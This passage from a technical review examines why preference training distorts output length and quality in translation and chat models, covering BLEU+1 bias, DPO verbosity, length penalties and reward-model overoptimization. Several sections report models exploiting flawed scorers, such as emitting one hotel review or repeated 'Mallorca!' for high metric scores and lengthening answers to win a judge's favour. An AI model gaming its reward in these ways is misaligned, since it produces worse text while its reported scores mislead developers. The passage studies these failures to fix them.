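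Ordinary DPO also helps because training nearly stops once the model clearly prefers the clean output. None of this would protect a model trained with a loss like the one that made Llama-2 collapse. A model that loops less often may also still have the underlying tendency to loop. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that accompany repetition in 23 language models and tracked how training changed them. Supervised fine-tuning altered these states substantially, whereas reward-based training mostly kept them and changed how often the model entered them or how strongly they affected its output. If DPO also leaves these states mostly intact, an unfamiliar prompt could still trigger a loop.

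## Why outputs become too short or too long

A model stuck in a loop writes until it reaches its token limit, but most overlong answers contain no loop. They just say more than the task needs. Translations can fail the other way, reading smoothly while leaving words out. A drift in length can come from four places:

- **The score.** A metric or judge may favour a certain length regardless of quality.
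- **The loss.** Its formula may turn a difference in length into a difference in margin.
- **The data.** The better outputs may tend to be longer or shorter, or the inputs may have unusual lengths.
- **Decoding.** The method that picks the tokens may end the text too early or too late.

PRO made translations too short, while DPO usually makes answers too long. Translation researchers made more progress in finding the cause because they could change the score, the tuning method and the data one at a time.

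### A missing one in BLEU+1

On three Arabic–English tuning sets, Nakov and colleagues found that PRO's translations were 95% to 98% of the reference length, while MERT's were within 1% of it. The problem was familiar enough that Moses, a widely used translation toolkit, had an option to run a few rounds of MERT after PRO to correct the length.

They traced most of it to BLEU+1. To avoid scores of zero for single sentences, BLEU+1 adds one to both counts in each precision:

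$$p_n = \frac{m_n + 1}{h_n + 1}$$

Here $h_n$ is the number of $n$-word sequences in the candidate and $m_n$ is the number that match the reference. An extra match implies an extra word in the reference, but the brevity penalty still uses the original reference length. The penalty for a missing word is therefore too small relative to the gain in precision.

Suppose the reference is "the talks ended last night". One candidate has the wrong verb and the other has none.

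| | the talks stopped last night | the talks last night |
|---|---|---|
| Matching runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 0, 0 |
| All runs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Smoothed precision (geometric mean) | 0.452 | 0.595 |
| Brevity penalty, reference length 5 | 1.000 | 0.779 |
| BLEU+1 | 0.452 | **0.463** |
| Brevity penalty, reference length 6 | 0.819 | 0.607 |
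| BLEU+1 with the longer reference | **0.370** | 0.361 |

BLEU+1 ranks the candidate without a verb higher. Adding one to the reference length, as the precision formula already implies, reverses the order. PRO would discard this pair because the scores differ by less than 0.05, but the same bias toward shorter candidates affects pairs whose scores differ more. The bias is strongest in short sentences, where adding one changes the counts most.

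BLEU+1 also scores each sentence alone. Standard BLEU adds up lengths over a whole test set, so a translation that is two words too long offsets one that is two words too short, which can't happen when sentences are scored separately. Nakov and colleagues suggest that each translation then stays slightly short because this keeps its precision high, and the small shortfalls add up.

Exchanging scores between tuning methods showed that BLEU+1, rather than PRO's ranking loss, caused most of the bias toward short output. When PRO used a version of BLEU that scores each candidate together with a running record of other translations, its output matched the reference length exactly on all three tuning sets. When MIRA, which updates the weights sentence by sentence and normally gets the length right, used BLEU+1, its output fell to between 97% and 99% of the reference length. PRO's output was still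 somewhat shorter than MIRA's under the same score, so part of the bias comes from PRO itself, perhaps from how it selects pairs.

The next table gives the ratio of output length to reference length on the tuning set, with the change in test BLEU in brackets. The news and web data had four reference translations per sentence, and the TED talks had one. The last column gives results with the TED tuning and test sets swapped.

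| Score used in PRO | News and web | TED talks | TED talks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| One added to the reference length | 0.988 (+0.20) | 0.987 (+0.04) | 0.991 (+0.65) |
| The same, minus the precision for no matches | 0.992 (+0.34) | 0.996 (−0.01) | 1.003 (+0.62) |
| Bonus for output longer than the reference | 0.992 (+0.36) | 1.024 (−0.71) | 1.033 (−0.05) |
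| Bonus, with reference length rescaled each round | 0.993 (+0.37) | 1.030 (−0.92) | 1.037 (−0.36) |
| BLEU with a running record | 1.000 (+0.14) | 1.000 (−0.14) | 1.000 (+0.29) |

The best repairs gained only 0.37 BLEU points on news and web text and 0.65 on the swapped TED sets. The right length did not guarantee the best translation, since the running record gave a perfect length ratio but never the highest BLEU. The bonus that helped on news overcorrected on the TED sets, making translations too long and worse. When Nakov and colleagues combined the bonus and the rescaling with a more elaborate smoothing of precision, the translations became extremely long and lost seven BLEU points on the news and web data.

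### Length learned from the tuning sentences

Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied the same tuning methods to the shortest half, the middle half and the longest half of the sentences in each tuning set. They measured verbosity, the number of translated words per source word. The verbosity of MERT's translations had a correlation of 0.98 with that of the reference translations, compared with 0.44 for PRO.

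The length of PRO's translations depended on the length of the source sentences used for tuning. Tuning on short sentences made translations slightly shorter than the references, and tuning on longer sentences made them increasingly longer than the references. The correlation between source length and the output-to-reference length ratio was 0.67 on the tuning data and between 0.34 and 0.64 on unseen test sets.

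On Arabic–English with one reference per sentence, the length of the tuning sentences made a large difference. Tuning on the shortest half of the data produced output that was 89.4% of the reference length and scored 27.44 BLEU. Tuning on the longest half raised these figures to 96.9% and 29.51, better than the 93.4% and 28.88 from the full set. Repairing BLEU+1 and tuning on the full set did slightly better still, with 97.9% and 29.68.

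Nakov and Vogel (2017), in *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation*, tested whether more data or a better genre match explained the gain from long sentences. They ruled out more data because the score rose as they removed more of the short sentences, and a better genre match because the longest half matched the test set worst. However, longer Arabic sentences also tend to have more verbose English references, so selecting them changes both sentence length and reference verbosity.

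A phrase-based system has an explicit control for length, the word penalty, and tuning on longer sentences reduced it. The learned weights for reordering and word-by-word translation also changed. A model trained with DPO has no such control. The length of its output depends on the probability of the end marker at every position, and the parameters that set this probability also determine everything else in the text.

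### Short output from decoding

Neural translation models can produce outputs that are too short even without being trained on a score. Searching for the most probable translation favors short outputs, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Suppose a model gives the empty translation, which is only an end marker, a probability of 0.001. A good translation of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each has a total probability of about 0.0008, so the empty translation is more probable. Some real translation models assign the empty translation a higher probability than any other output. Beam search with a narrow beam often misses it, so a wider beam can make translations shorter and worse.

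The usual fix was length normalization, which divides each candidate's log-probability by its number of tokens. In the example, the empty translation then scores −6.9 and the good one −0.36. But normalization can also favor outputs that are too long, because predictable filler raises the average. Adding 100 tokens at −0.2 each to a 100-token text that averages −1 raises its score to −0.6.

SimPO divides by length in the same way, but it does so to train the model instead of to choose among candidates from a fixed model. Chat models usually sample their tokens instead of searching for the most probable answer, so this decoding bias cannot explain why preference training makes their answers longer.

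### How a summed margin depends on length

DPO's implicit reward is the sum of the log-ratios of a response's tokens, multiplied by $\beta$. A token's log-ratio is the change in its log-probability since training began. Consider two equally good responses of 300 and 200 tokens. If every token has a log-ratio of +0.01, the sums are 3 and 2, so the longer response gets a higher reward only because of its length. If every token has a log-ratio of −0.01, the sums are −3 and −2, and the shorter response gets the higher reward.

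Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this dependence makes DPO verbose. They say DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, so such pairs contribute more to training. The formula alone does not establish this. A longer response adds more terms to the gradient, but DPO multiplies the whole gradient by a weight that shrinks as the margin between the two responses' rewards grows, so an overestimated margin makes the update smaller.

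Another problem for this account is that likelihood displacement often makes the total log-ratio negative for chosen responses in the training data. When it is negative, length counts against a long chosen response instead of in its favour.

The sum has another consequence, which follows from a line of algebra. If every token's log-ratio changes by the same amount $\varepsilon$, the margin changes by

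$$\beta\,\varepsilon\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

When the rejected response is longer, the loss falls if every token in both responses becomes less likely. When the chosen response is longer, the loss falls if every token becomes more likely. This may be one reason pairs with a longer rejected response were so common among those that caused displacement. We can't predict from this how long the model's own answers will be.

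### How much longer the answers get

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how the method changed the length of Pythia 2.8B's answers. They trained the model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses were only about 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the datasets. Many answers were longer than almost any the models were trained on. A lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point, made answers even longer.

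Most of the growth came early in training, with answers on the dialogues nearly doubling in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers peaked at the same point. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learned to write longer ones, as the easiest way to raise that rate, and learned little else.

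Researchers looked for the cause in DPO's implicit reward. On responses from the dataset, the reward had little or no correlation with length. On the trained model's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. The researchers concluded that DPO learns a reward that looks unbiased on its training data but favours longer answers on unfamiliar text.

Some of that correlation would appear even without a preference for length. When a model samples its own tokens, the expected log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative, so the sum tends to grow with the length of the answer, as in the +0.01 example. The doubling in length is solid evidence of a bias, but the correlation is weaker evidence of its cause.

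### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues' repair goes back to the reinforcement learning objective from which DPO comes. They subtract a penalty of $\kappa$ per token from the reward and repeat the derivation. The partition function cancels as before, which leaves

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, s_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, s_\theta(y_l) + \kappa\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The extra term makes the model learn less from pairs in which length might explain the preference. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a gradient weight of 0.5. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the weight falls to 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

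The penalty brought answers much closer to their length before DPO. At the same $\beta$, GPT-4's verdicts were slightly better on dialogue and slightly worse on summaries, but neither difference was significant. Park and colleagues found a benefit when they compared models with similar answer lengths. Ordinary DPO needed a high $\beta$ to keep answers short, which also limited its other improvements. A model with the penalty and a lower $\beta$ had a win rate close to 20% higher on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries.

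Length is harder to control when DPO runs in several rounds. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model for three rounds. In the second and third rounds, the latest model generated new pairs of answers and a reward model ranked them. They compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, whose length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

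| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| After round 1, no penalty yet | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| After round 3, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| After round 3, with penalty from round 2 | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| The same, decoded with beam search | 1,914 | 54.6% | 55.1% |

The model trained without the penalty gave the longest answers and had the highest raw win rate, although Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition in them. With the penalty, answers were less than half as long and the length-controlled win rate was five points higher. Beam search shortened answers slightly more, as translation would suggest, but its effect was tiny compared with that of training.

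The penalized model also got worse at GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round and then fell to 66.4% in the second. The second round introduced the penalty, which might make the model less likely to write out its reasoning. But that round also replaced a public dataset with the model's own answers, so the penalty may not have caused the drop.

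### Comparing equal amounts of text

Other repairs remove length from the margin itself. Length-normalized DPO averages over tokens as SimPO does, but it keeps the reference model and so averages log-ratios. Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, draws the same number of tokens at random from both responses, as many as the shorter one has. A further option is to cut the longer response to the length of the shorter. For the two equally good responses from before, the scores are:

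| How the log-ratios enter the score | +0.01 per token (300 and 200 tokens) | −0.01 per token (300 and 200 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all tokens (DPO) | 3 and 2 | −3 and −2 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.01 and 0.01 | −0.01 and −0.01 |
| Sum of 200 tokens from each response | 2 and 2 | −2 and −2 |

All of these repairs work whether the bias is toward short or long outputs. Lu and colleagues chose sampling over averaging because averaging smooths out differences between tokens. They report less verbosity than with DPO and improvements of 5% to 12% on benchmarks.

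Cutting the longer response assumes that its beginning already shows which response is better. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tested this on 1,000 examples from UltraFeedback by estimating the quality of the finished responses from only their opening tokens. The gap in estimated quality between chosen and rejected responses appeared very early and then grew more and more slowly. This supports cutting for ordinary chat, but cutting is riskier for a mathematical solution, where the deciding error may be in the last line.

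The theoretical case for averaging log-probabilities over length is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (Malladi, 2024) assumes that a model labelling preference pairs gives each response a reward equal to its length times its true quality. Dividing by length then recovers the quality, and replacing quality with the average log-probability gives a loss like SimPO's. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says that it started from the desired result. It also has a sign problem, because log-probabilities are never positive. Multiplying their average by length therefore gives a reward that falls as responses get longer, but the derivation was meant to correct a reward that rises.

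Experiments give mixed results. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several losses and used a reward model to compare the answers with those from ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. Their loss demands a larger margin for stronger preferences. With that feature alone, the model won 54.8% of comparisons, and averaging the log-ratios raised this to 56.6%. In another version, which learns how uncertain the judgments are for each prompt, averaging raised the win rate from 55.8% to 65.3%, and answers went from 2% longer than DPO's to 4% shorter.

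On AlpacaEval, the version with both averaging and learned uncertainty reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. Without learned uncertainty it reached 17.8%, so averaging accounts for only part of the gain. Each result comes from a single training run. In the comparisons with DPO, answers also could not exceed 512 tokens, which would hide much of any growth in length.

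*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), whose method gives some tokens more weight than others, reports that dividing the reward by response length significantly lowered scores on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper also notes that this division effectively lowers $\beta$. For a response of 200 tokens, the reward becomes 200 times smaller, so a fair comparison needs a much larger $\beta$.

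Developers of released models have adopted averaging anyway. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) defines a general loss that divides implicit rewards by length and includes length-normalized DPO as a special case. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used length-normalized DPO on a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model. They set $\beta$ to 5, so the loss requires a margin of about 1 nat per token, far below the level at which per-token losses made Llama-2 collapse. The chosen solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

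The stated reason for averaging was to avoid favouring longer or shorter responses, but the solutions seem to have grown longer anyway. With a limit of about 128,000 tokens, DPO improved results on all seven mathematics benchmarks by 4 to 9 points, but with half that limit, four of the seven got worse. On BeyondAIME, a set of competition-style problems, the score was 2.3 points higher with the larger limit before DPO and 13.8 points higher after it. The simplest explanation is that many of the new solutions no longer fitted within the smaller limit. After reinforcement learning with a limit of about 65,000 tokens, the difference shrank to 0.8 points. The evaluations at the two limits also used different settings, so part of the difference may have another cause. If the solutions did grow, averaging removed the effect of length from the formula but not from the data, where a strong model's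 solutions may have been longer.

### Opposite errors from similar losses

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained models on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences from 227 human annotators, and DPO again made the answers longer. They argue that fixes for length alone, such as Park and colleagues' penalty and SamPO, leave other biases in place or replace one shortcut with another. Their own method adds a learned term to the margin whenever one response is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, so that this term captures the annotators' preference for length and the model doesn't learn it. The method removed about half of the increase in length.

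They also proved that preference data alone cannot determine how much of the preference for length to remove. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time. Longer responses may really be better, or all the annotators may share a bias toward length. Both explanations fit the votes equally well, so someone has to choose a target. By default, the method keeps the starting model's rate of long answers. Liu and colleagues aimed for about 2,000 characters because the leading models on AlpacaEval wrote that much.

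In translation, a reference shows roughly how long the output should be, so Nakov and colleagues could advise developers to try several repairs and keep the one whose ratio of output length to reference length was closest to 1. The same advice would work for DPO on tasks with reference outputs, such as translation or document transcription. Open-ended questions have no reference length, so an overcorrection is harder to notice.

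These results count against the premise that failures follow from the form of the objective. PRO and DPO both use a logistic loss on pairs, yet PRO's output was a few percent too short, while DPO's was often twice as long as its training data. PRO's error also nearly disappeared when only the score changed. Someone in 2023 who knew PRO's history and reasoned from the shared loss would have predicted short answers from DPO. Reasoning from the cause that Nakov and colleagues found would have worked better, because it involves how the pairs are ranked, and judges of chat responses often favour length.

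A direct test would be to train one translation model with DPO on pairs ranked by BLEU+1, and another on the same candidates ranked by the repaired version of BLEU+1. If the ranking score determines whether outputs become too short or too long, the first model should produce shorter translations than the second, even though DPO sums its log-ratios in both cases.

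## Scorers and annotators that reward bad text

Ranking the same translations with two versions of BLEU+1, then training with the same loss on each ranking, would test the score. Keeping the labels fixed and changing the loss would test the loss. Both tests are useful because a loss can fail even on perfectly labelled pairs, and a loss that works as intended will still learn any mistakes in the labels. If replacing the score or the loss removes a failure, the one replaced was part of the cause. Sometimes both contribute, since a flaw in the labels may do damage only under certain losses.

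### Changing the score under a fixed loss

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models by likelihood and then continued with MRT, using a different score each time. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are neural networks that predict human ratings of a translation. BERTScore compares word representations, and BARTScore uses the probability a language model assigns to a text. The table shows the English–German results when each score peaked.

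| Score used in MRT | Change in that score | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19% | −32% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% |

A lower BLEU score can simply mean more paraphrasing, and UniTE scores rose when MRT maximized COMET. But when MRT maximized BLEURT, the scores from every other metric collapsed. The model translated 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences as one of two nearly identical German hotel reviews, which BLEURT scored between 0.83 and 0.90 even when the reference was "123" or "a". In German–English, the model trained on BARTScore often wrote "Mallorca!" repeatedly.

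Since only the score changed between runs, BLEURT and BARTScore must have contributed to these failures. But BLEURT caused no such failures in translation into English, so the flaw also depends on the language. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German training data, which would make such sentences easy for the model to write, and they suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET stopped the model from repeating the same few sentences. However, Yan and colleagues compared the metrics only with one another, so they would miss a flaw that all of them share.

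### Rewards that need a length or language check

Some scorers have flaws that are visible in their formulas. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) wanted a reward that gives credit for paraphrases, so they represented each sentence by the average of its word-piece vectors and measured the cosine similarity between translation and reference. Writing a sentence twice leaves its average unchanged, so the score doesn't penalize repetition. Models trained on this score alone could produce long sentences, often with repeated words.

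A penalty on outputs longer than the reference overcorrected and favoured short ones. Wieting and colleagues therefore penalized any difference between the output length $|h|$ and the reference length $|r|$:

$$\text{reward} = \Big(e^{\,1 - \max(|r|,|h|)/\min(|r|,|h|)}\Big)^{0.25} \times \text{similarity}$$

An output twice or half as long as the reference loses 22% of its reward. In human ratings of translations into English, MRT with this reward beat MRT with BLEU for Czech, German and Russian, but not for Turkish, where the starting model was weakest and repetition remained a significant problem. A length penalty cannot prevent repetition that replaces other words.

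Quality-estimation (QE) models need no reference translation, which makes them attractive as rewards but removes the obvious check on length. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) sampled eight translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest QE score and trained the model to make it more likely. Their method never trains the model to make a rejected translation less likely, so the mechanisms behind displacement and squeezing cannot operate.

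Training a translation model on its own highest-scoring outputs failed when a quality estimation (QE) model scored some bad translations above correct ones. The QE model gave 2.84 to the correct translation "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", but 5.60 to the same words followed by five invented rules, and 4.58 to a German version although the target language was English. Such errors were rare at first but spread quickly, because each round trained the model on the outputs that scored highest.

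The worst case was a model translating between English, Ukrainian and Czech. During training, its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, while its COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6. COMET resembles the QE model that supplied the reward, so a developer who checked only COMET would have reported an improvement.

He and colleagues then discarded candidates in the wrong language or with an implausible ratio of output length to source length. With these two checks, BLEURT rose to 65.9 in the same setting. Professional translators compared a model trained this way with its starting model. They judged the trained model's output as good as or better than the starting model's in 92.5% of cases for English–Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese–English. They did not compare models trained with and without the checks.

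### Fluent translations with something missing

Length and language checks rarely catch a fluent translation that omits a few words. *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer QE models on HalOmi, a set of translations in which people marked omissions and hallucinations (invented content). It also tested Coverage, a large language model's estimate of how much of the source a translation preserves. The table shows each score's correlation with the human labels, first excluding partial errors and then including them.

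| Score | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| XCOMET | 0.73 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 0.70 |
| Coverage | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.77 → 0.77 |

Wang and colleagues call this a systematic blind spot, which is a little strong. The drop is large only for omissions, where Coverage also gets worse. KIWI-XXL penalizes partial omissions, giving them an average of 36 points out of 100, compared with 64 for translations with no omission.

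Scorers can still rank individual pairs in the wrong order. A German notice asks people to recycle only completely emptied containers. KIWI-XXL gave 69.4 to a translation that left out both "only" and "completely", and 45.5 to an awkwardly worded one that kept "only". A model trained on this pair would learn to prefer the translation that omits more.

M2PO multiplies the QE score by 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on a language model's rating of how faithful the translation is. This corrects a case in which a Chinese translation with the English word "evacuated" left in it had outscored a correct one. It does not correct the German pair. The less faithful translation is multiplied by 0.7 and the other by 1, but the less faithful one still scores higher, 48.6 to 45.5, at least before M2PO adds a second term based on the model's own confidence.

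The full M2PO method reduced the share of translations with partial errors from 7.6% to 3.0%, while CPO with ordinary KIWI-XXL labels reduced it only to 6.1%. M2PO also trains on several pairs per sentence, so better labels do not explain the whole difference. Without the faithfulness factor, M2PO scored higher than CPO on XCOMET, which estimates quality (89.3 against 88.6), but slightly lower on Coverage, which estimates faithfulness (97.0 against 97.1).

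Human ratings give another reason for caution about systems tuned on a metric. For English–Chinese, the results were:

| System | XCOMET | Human rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.6 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 4.11 |
| M2PO | 89.7 | 4.14 |

XCOMET, which is closely related to the KIWI-XXL reward, scores M2PO 2.5 points higher than GPT-4o-mini, but human raters found almost no difference. Google's translation team saw a similar gap in 2016, when training on BLEU raised BLEU scores but not human ratings. But XCOMET already overrated M2PO's starting model relative to GPT-4o-mini, so tuning on a related metric cannot fully explain the gap. The raters also saw only 150 sentences for this language pair, from a sample that deliberately included difficult cases, while the XCOMET scores cover the full test set.

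### Changing the loss on fixed labels

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) ran the reverse experiment in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* For each source sentence, they took a translation from their starting model, one from GPT-4 and a human reference, and used a metric to pick the best and worst of the three. They then trained one model with CPO on these pairs and another by likelihood on the best translations alone. The table gives results for translation out of English. The metric chrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

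| Metric that chose the pairs | Training | xCOMET-QE | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Starting model | 91.9 | 49.5 |
| xCOMET-QE | Likelihood | 92.4 | 50.3 |
| xCOMET-QE | CPO | 92.8 | 47.7 |
| chrF | Likelihood | 92.2 | 50.3 |
| chrF | CPO | 88.9 | 42.5 |

CPO training on preference pairs chosen with xCOMET-QE raised xCOMET-QE scores but lowered chrF, while likelihood training raised both. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether the fall in chrF means worse translations or just different wording.

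When chrF labels the preference pairs, the reference is always the chosen translation because it matches itself perfectly, so no label is wrong by chrF's standard. CPO still lost seven points of chrF when trained on these labels, even though its loss function includes a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen translation. The loss function was not the only cause of the drop, since CPO raised chrF to 51.1 when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the references from the candidates.

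### How much of a preference is length

Labels for chat data come from people or from models trained to imitate them, and both often favour longer answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much this matters in RLHF. They trained reward models on three datasets, then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximize each model's reward. They sorted the answers from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide, so that any reward gain within a bin could not come from a large change in length.

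| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human raters | Upvotes | Automatic |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The last row comes from runs that replaced the reward model with a simple formula for closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the answers from these runs to the starting model's answers about as often as they preferred answers from ordinary PPO.

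Length alone doesn't explain these judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the model trained for length wrote only 118 tokens on average, compared with 230 after ordinary PPO and 100 before training. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the average was 141 tokens but the win rate was only 48%. Training for length must therefore have improved something besides length. They suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to become more descriptive.

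They also rebalanced the preference data so that longer answers didn't win more often. On WebGPT, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, which suggests that it had learned little except to favour length. But another version of the reward model reached 62.5% with a correlation of only 0.35 between reward and length, so the human labels did contain information about more than length. On RLCD, rebalancing barely lowered the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.62, so a model can evidently learn to favour length even from data in which longer answers don't win more often.

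Park and colleagues cite a comparison of 13-billion-parameter models, judged by GPT-4, in which win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens per answer. We can't tell from this correlation how much of GPT-4's preference is bias, because better models may also write fuller answers.

### Over-optimization

A scorer can also mislead when all its training labels were correct by the chosen standard. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators to label the training data for a proxy reward model. Too much optimization against the proxy can lower the gold score. Annotator bias can't explain this, because the labels came from the gold model itself. The proxy has seen a limited number of examples and makes mistakes on text unlike them.

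For reinforcement learning, they described the gold score $R$ as a function of how far the model has moved from its starting point:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. If it reaches zero at a KL divergence of 100 nats, for instance, the best model was at about 13.5 nats.

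DPO can have this problem too, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates followed the same hump-shaped curve, rising and then falling as the models moved further from the reference model. With a low $\beta$, most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch.

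The smallest model, with one billion parameters, declined almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under IPO. Park and colleagues' length penalty did not remove the hump and may have made it worse, so excess length cannot be the only cause. Rafailov and colleagues blame the loss function, which many models can minimize, including some that put most of their probability on responses outside the data. GPT-4's preferences may also have affected the shape of the curves.

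Li and colleagues' 2026 runs on UltraFeedback suggest that the size of the decline still depends heavily on the loss. Tripling the training budget barely changed DPO's win rate but nearly halved that of SimPO after supervised fine-tuning.

### Which failures need bad labels

Likelihood displacement can occur without label errors. The post-edited pairs that Berger and colleagues used were about as reliable as preference data can be. Yet after IPO training on the English–German pairs, both translations became less likely on the test set, while the gap between their average log-probabilities per token grew from 0.05 to 0.13. Rafailov and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a small network, which chose among three actions at each step, on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

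They also give a reason to expect displacement even when training succeeds. Suppose supervised fine-tuning has made the reference model's outputs follow the same distribution as the chosen responses. The average change in a chosen response's log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[s_\theta(y_w)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

which is never positive. Any change to the model's distribution lowers this average, however good the labels are. Real fine-tuning matches the two distributions only approximately, so the average can rise in practice. In their summarization runs, win rates improved as the chosen responses first became less likely and worsened only after the fall had gone further.

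Bad labels cause displacement only if the loss also lowers the likelihood of other responses. If training only raises the likelihood of chosen responses, as He and colleagues' method does, a bad label makes a bad response more likely.

Labels or scores alone can cause length bias, as the similarity reward does toward long output and BLEU+1 does toward short output. It is less certain whether DPO would lengthen answers without any such bias. In Park and colleagues' experiments, answers grew far more than the labels' slight preference for longer answers would explain, so training must have amplified that preference. But even a small preference may be enough to start the growth.

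Generation collapse can come from the scorer or from the training loss. MRT with BARTScore produced "Mallorca!" repeated many times because BARTScore rewarded it, while MRT with other scores did not. Trained on the same pairs and labels, Llama-2 collapsed under the per-token ranking loss but not under DPO.

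## Keeping a likelihood term or a reference model in the loss

Llama-2 collapsed when trained with a loss that only compared responses with each other. Such a loss doesn't keep the chosen response's own probability from falling, so an obvious fix is to add a likelihood term for that response. Translation researchers combined likelihood with reward training from the beginning, at first because training failed without it. Several variants of DPO also include a likelihood term. DPO itself keeps a reference model in its loss, but this restrains training much less than one might expect.

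### How translation mixed likelihood with reward

In MIXER, the mixture changed over time. For translation, Ranzato and colleagues first trained on likelihood alone for 25 epochs. Then the model wrote the last three words of each sentence itself and REINFORCE trained it on those, while likelihood training continued on the words before them. Every five epochs, the boundary moved three words closer to the start of the sentence. At stage $k$, the loss for a reference of $T$ words is in effect

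$$L_k = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-3k} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid x, w_{<t}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[r\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the words that the model writes itself. For a 25-word sentence, the likelihood part is gone by the ninth stage. MIXER therefore used likelihood to get training started and not to hold the model in place afterwards. The gradual change mattered too, since a fixed mixture of the two losses made no progress from random weights. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, a 2016 paper on describing pictures, found MIXER very sensitive to the schedule.

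Google's translation team kept the likelihood term permanently. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives the objective, to be maximized, as

$$O_{\text{mixed}} = 0.017 \cdot O_{\text{likelihood}} + O_{\text{reward}}$$

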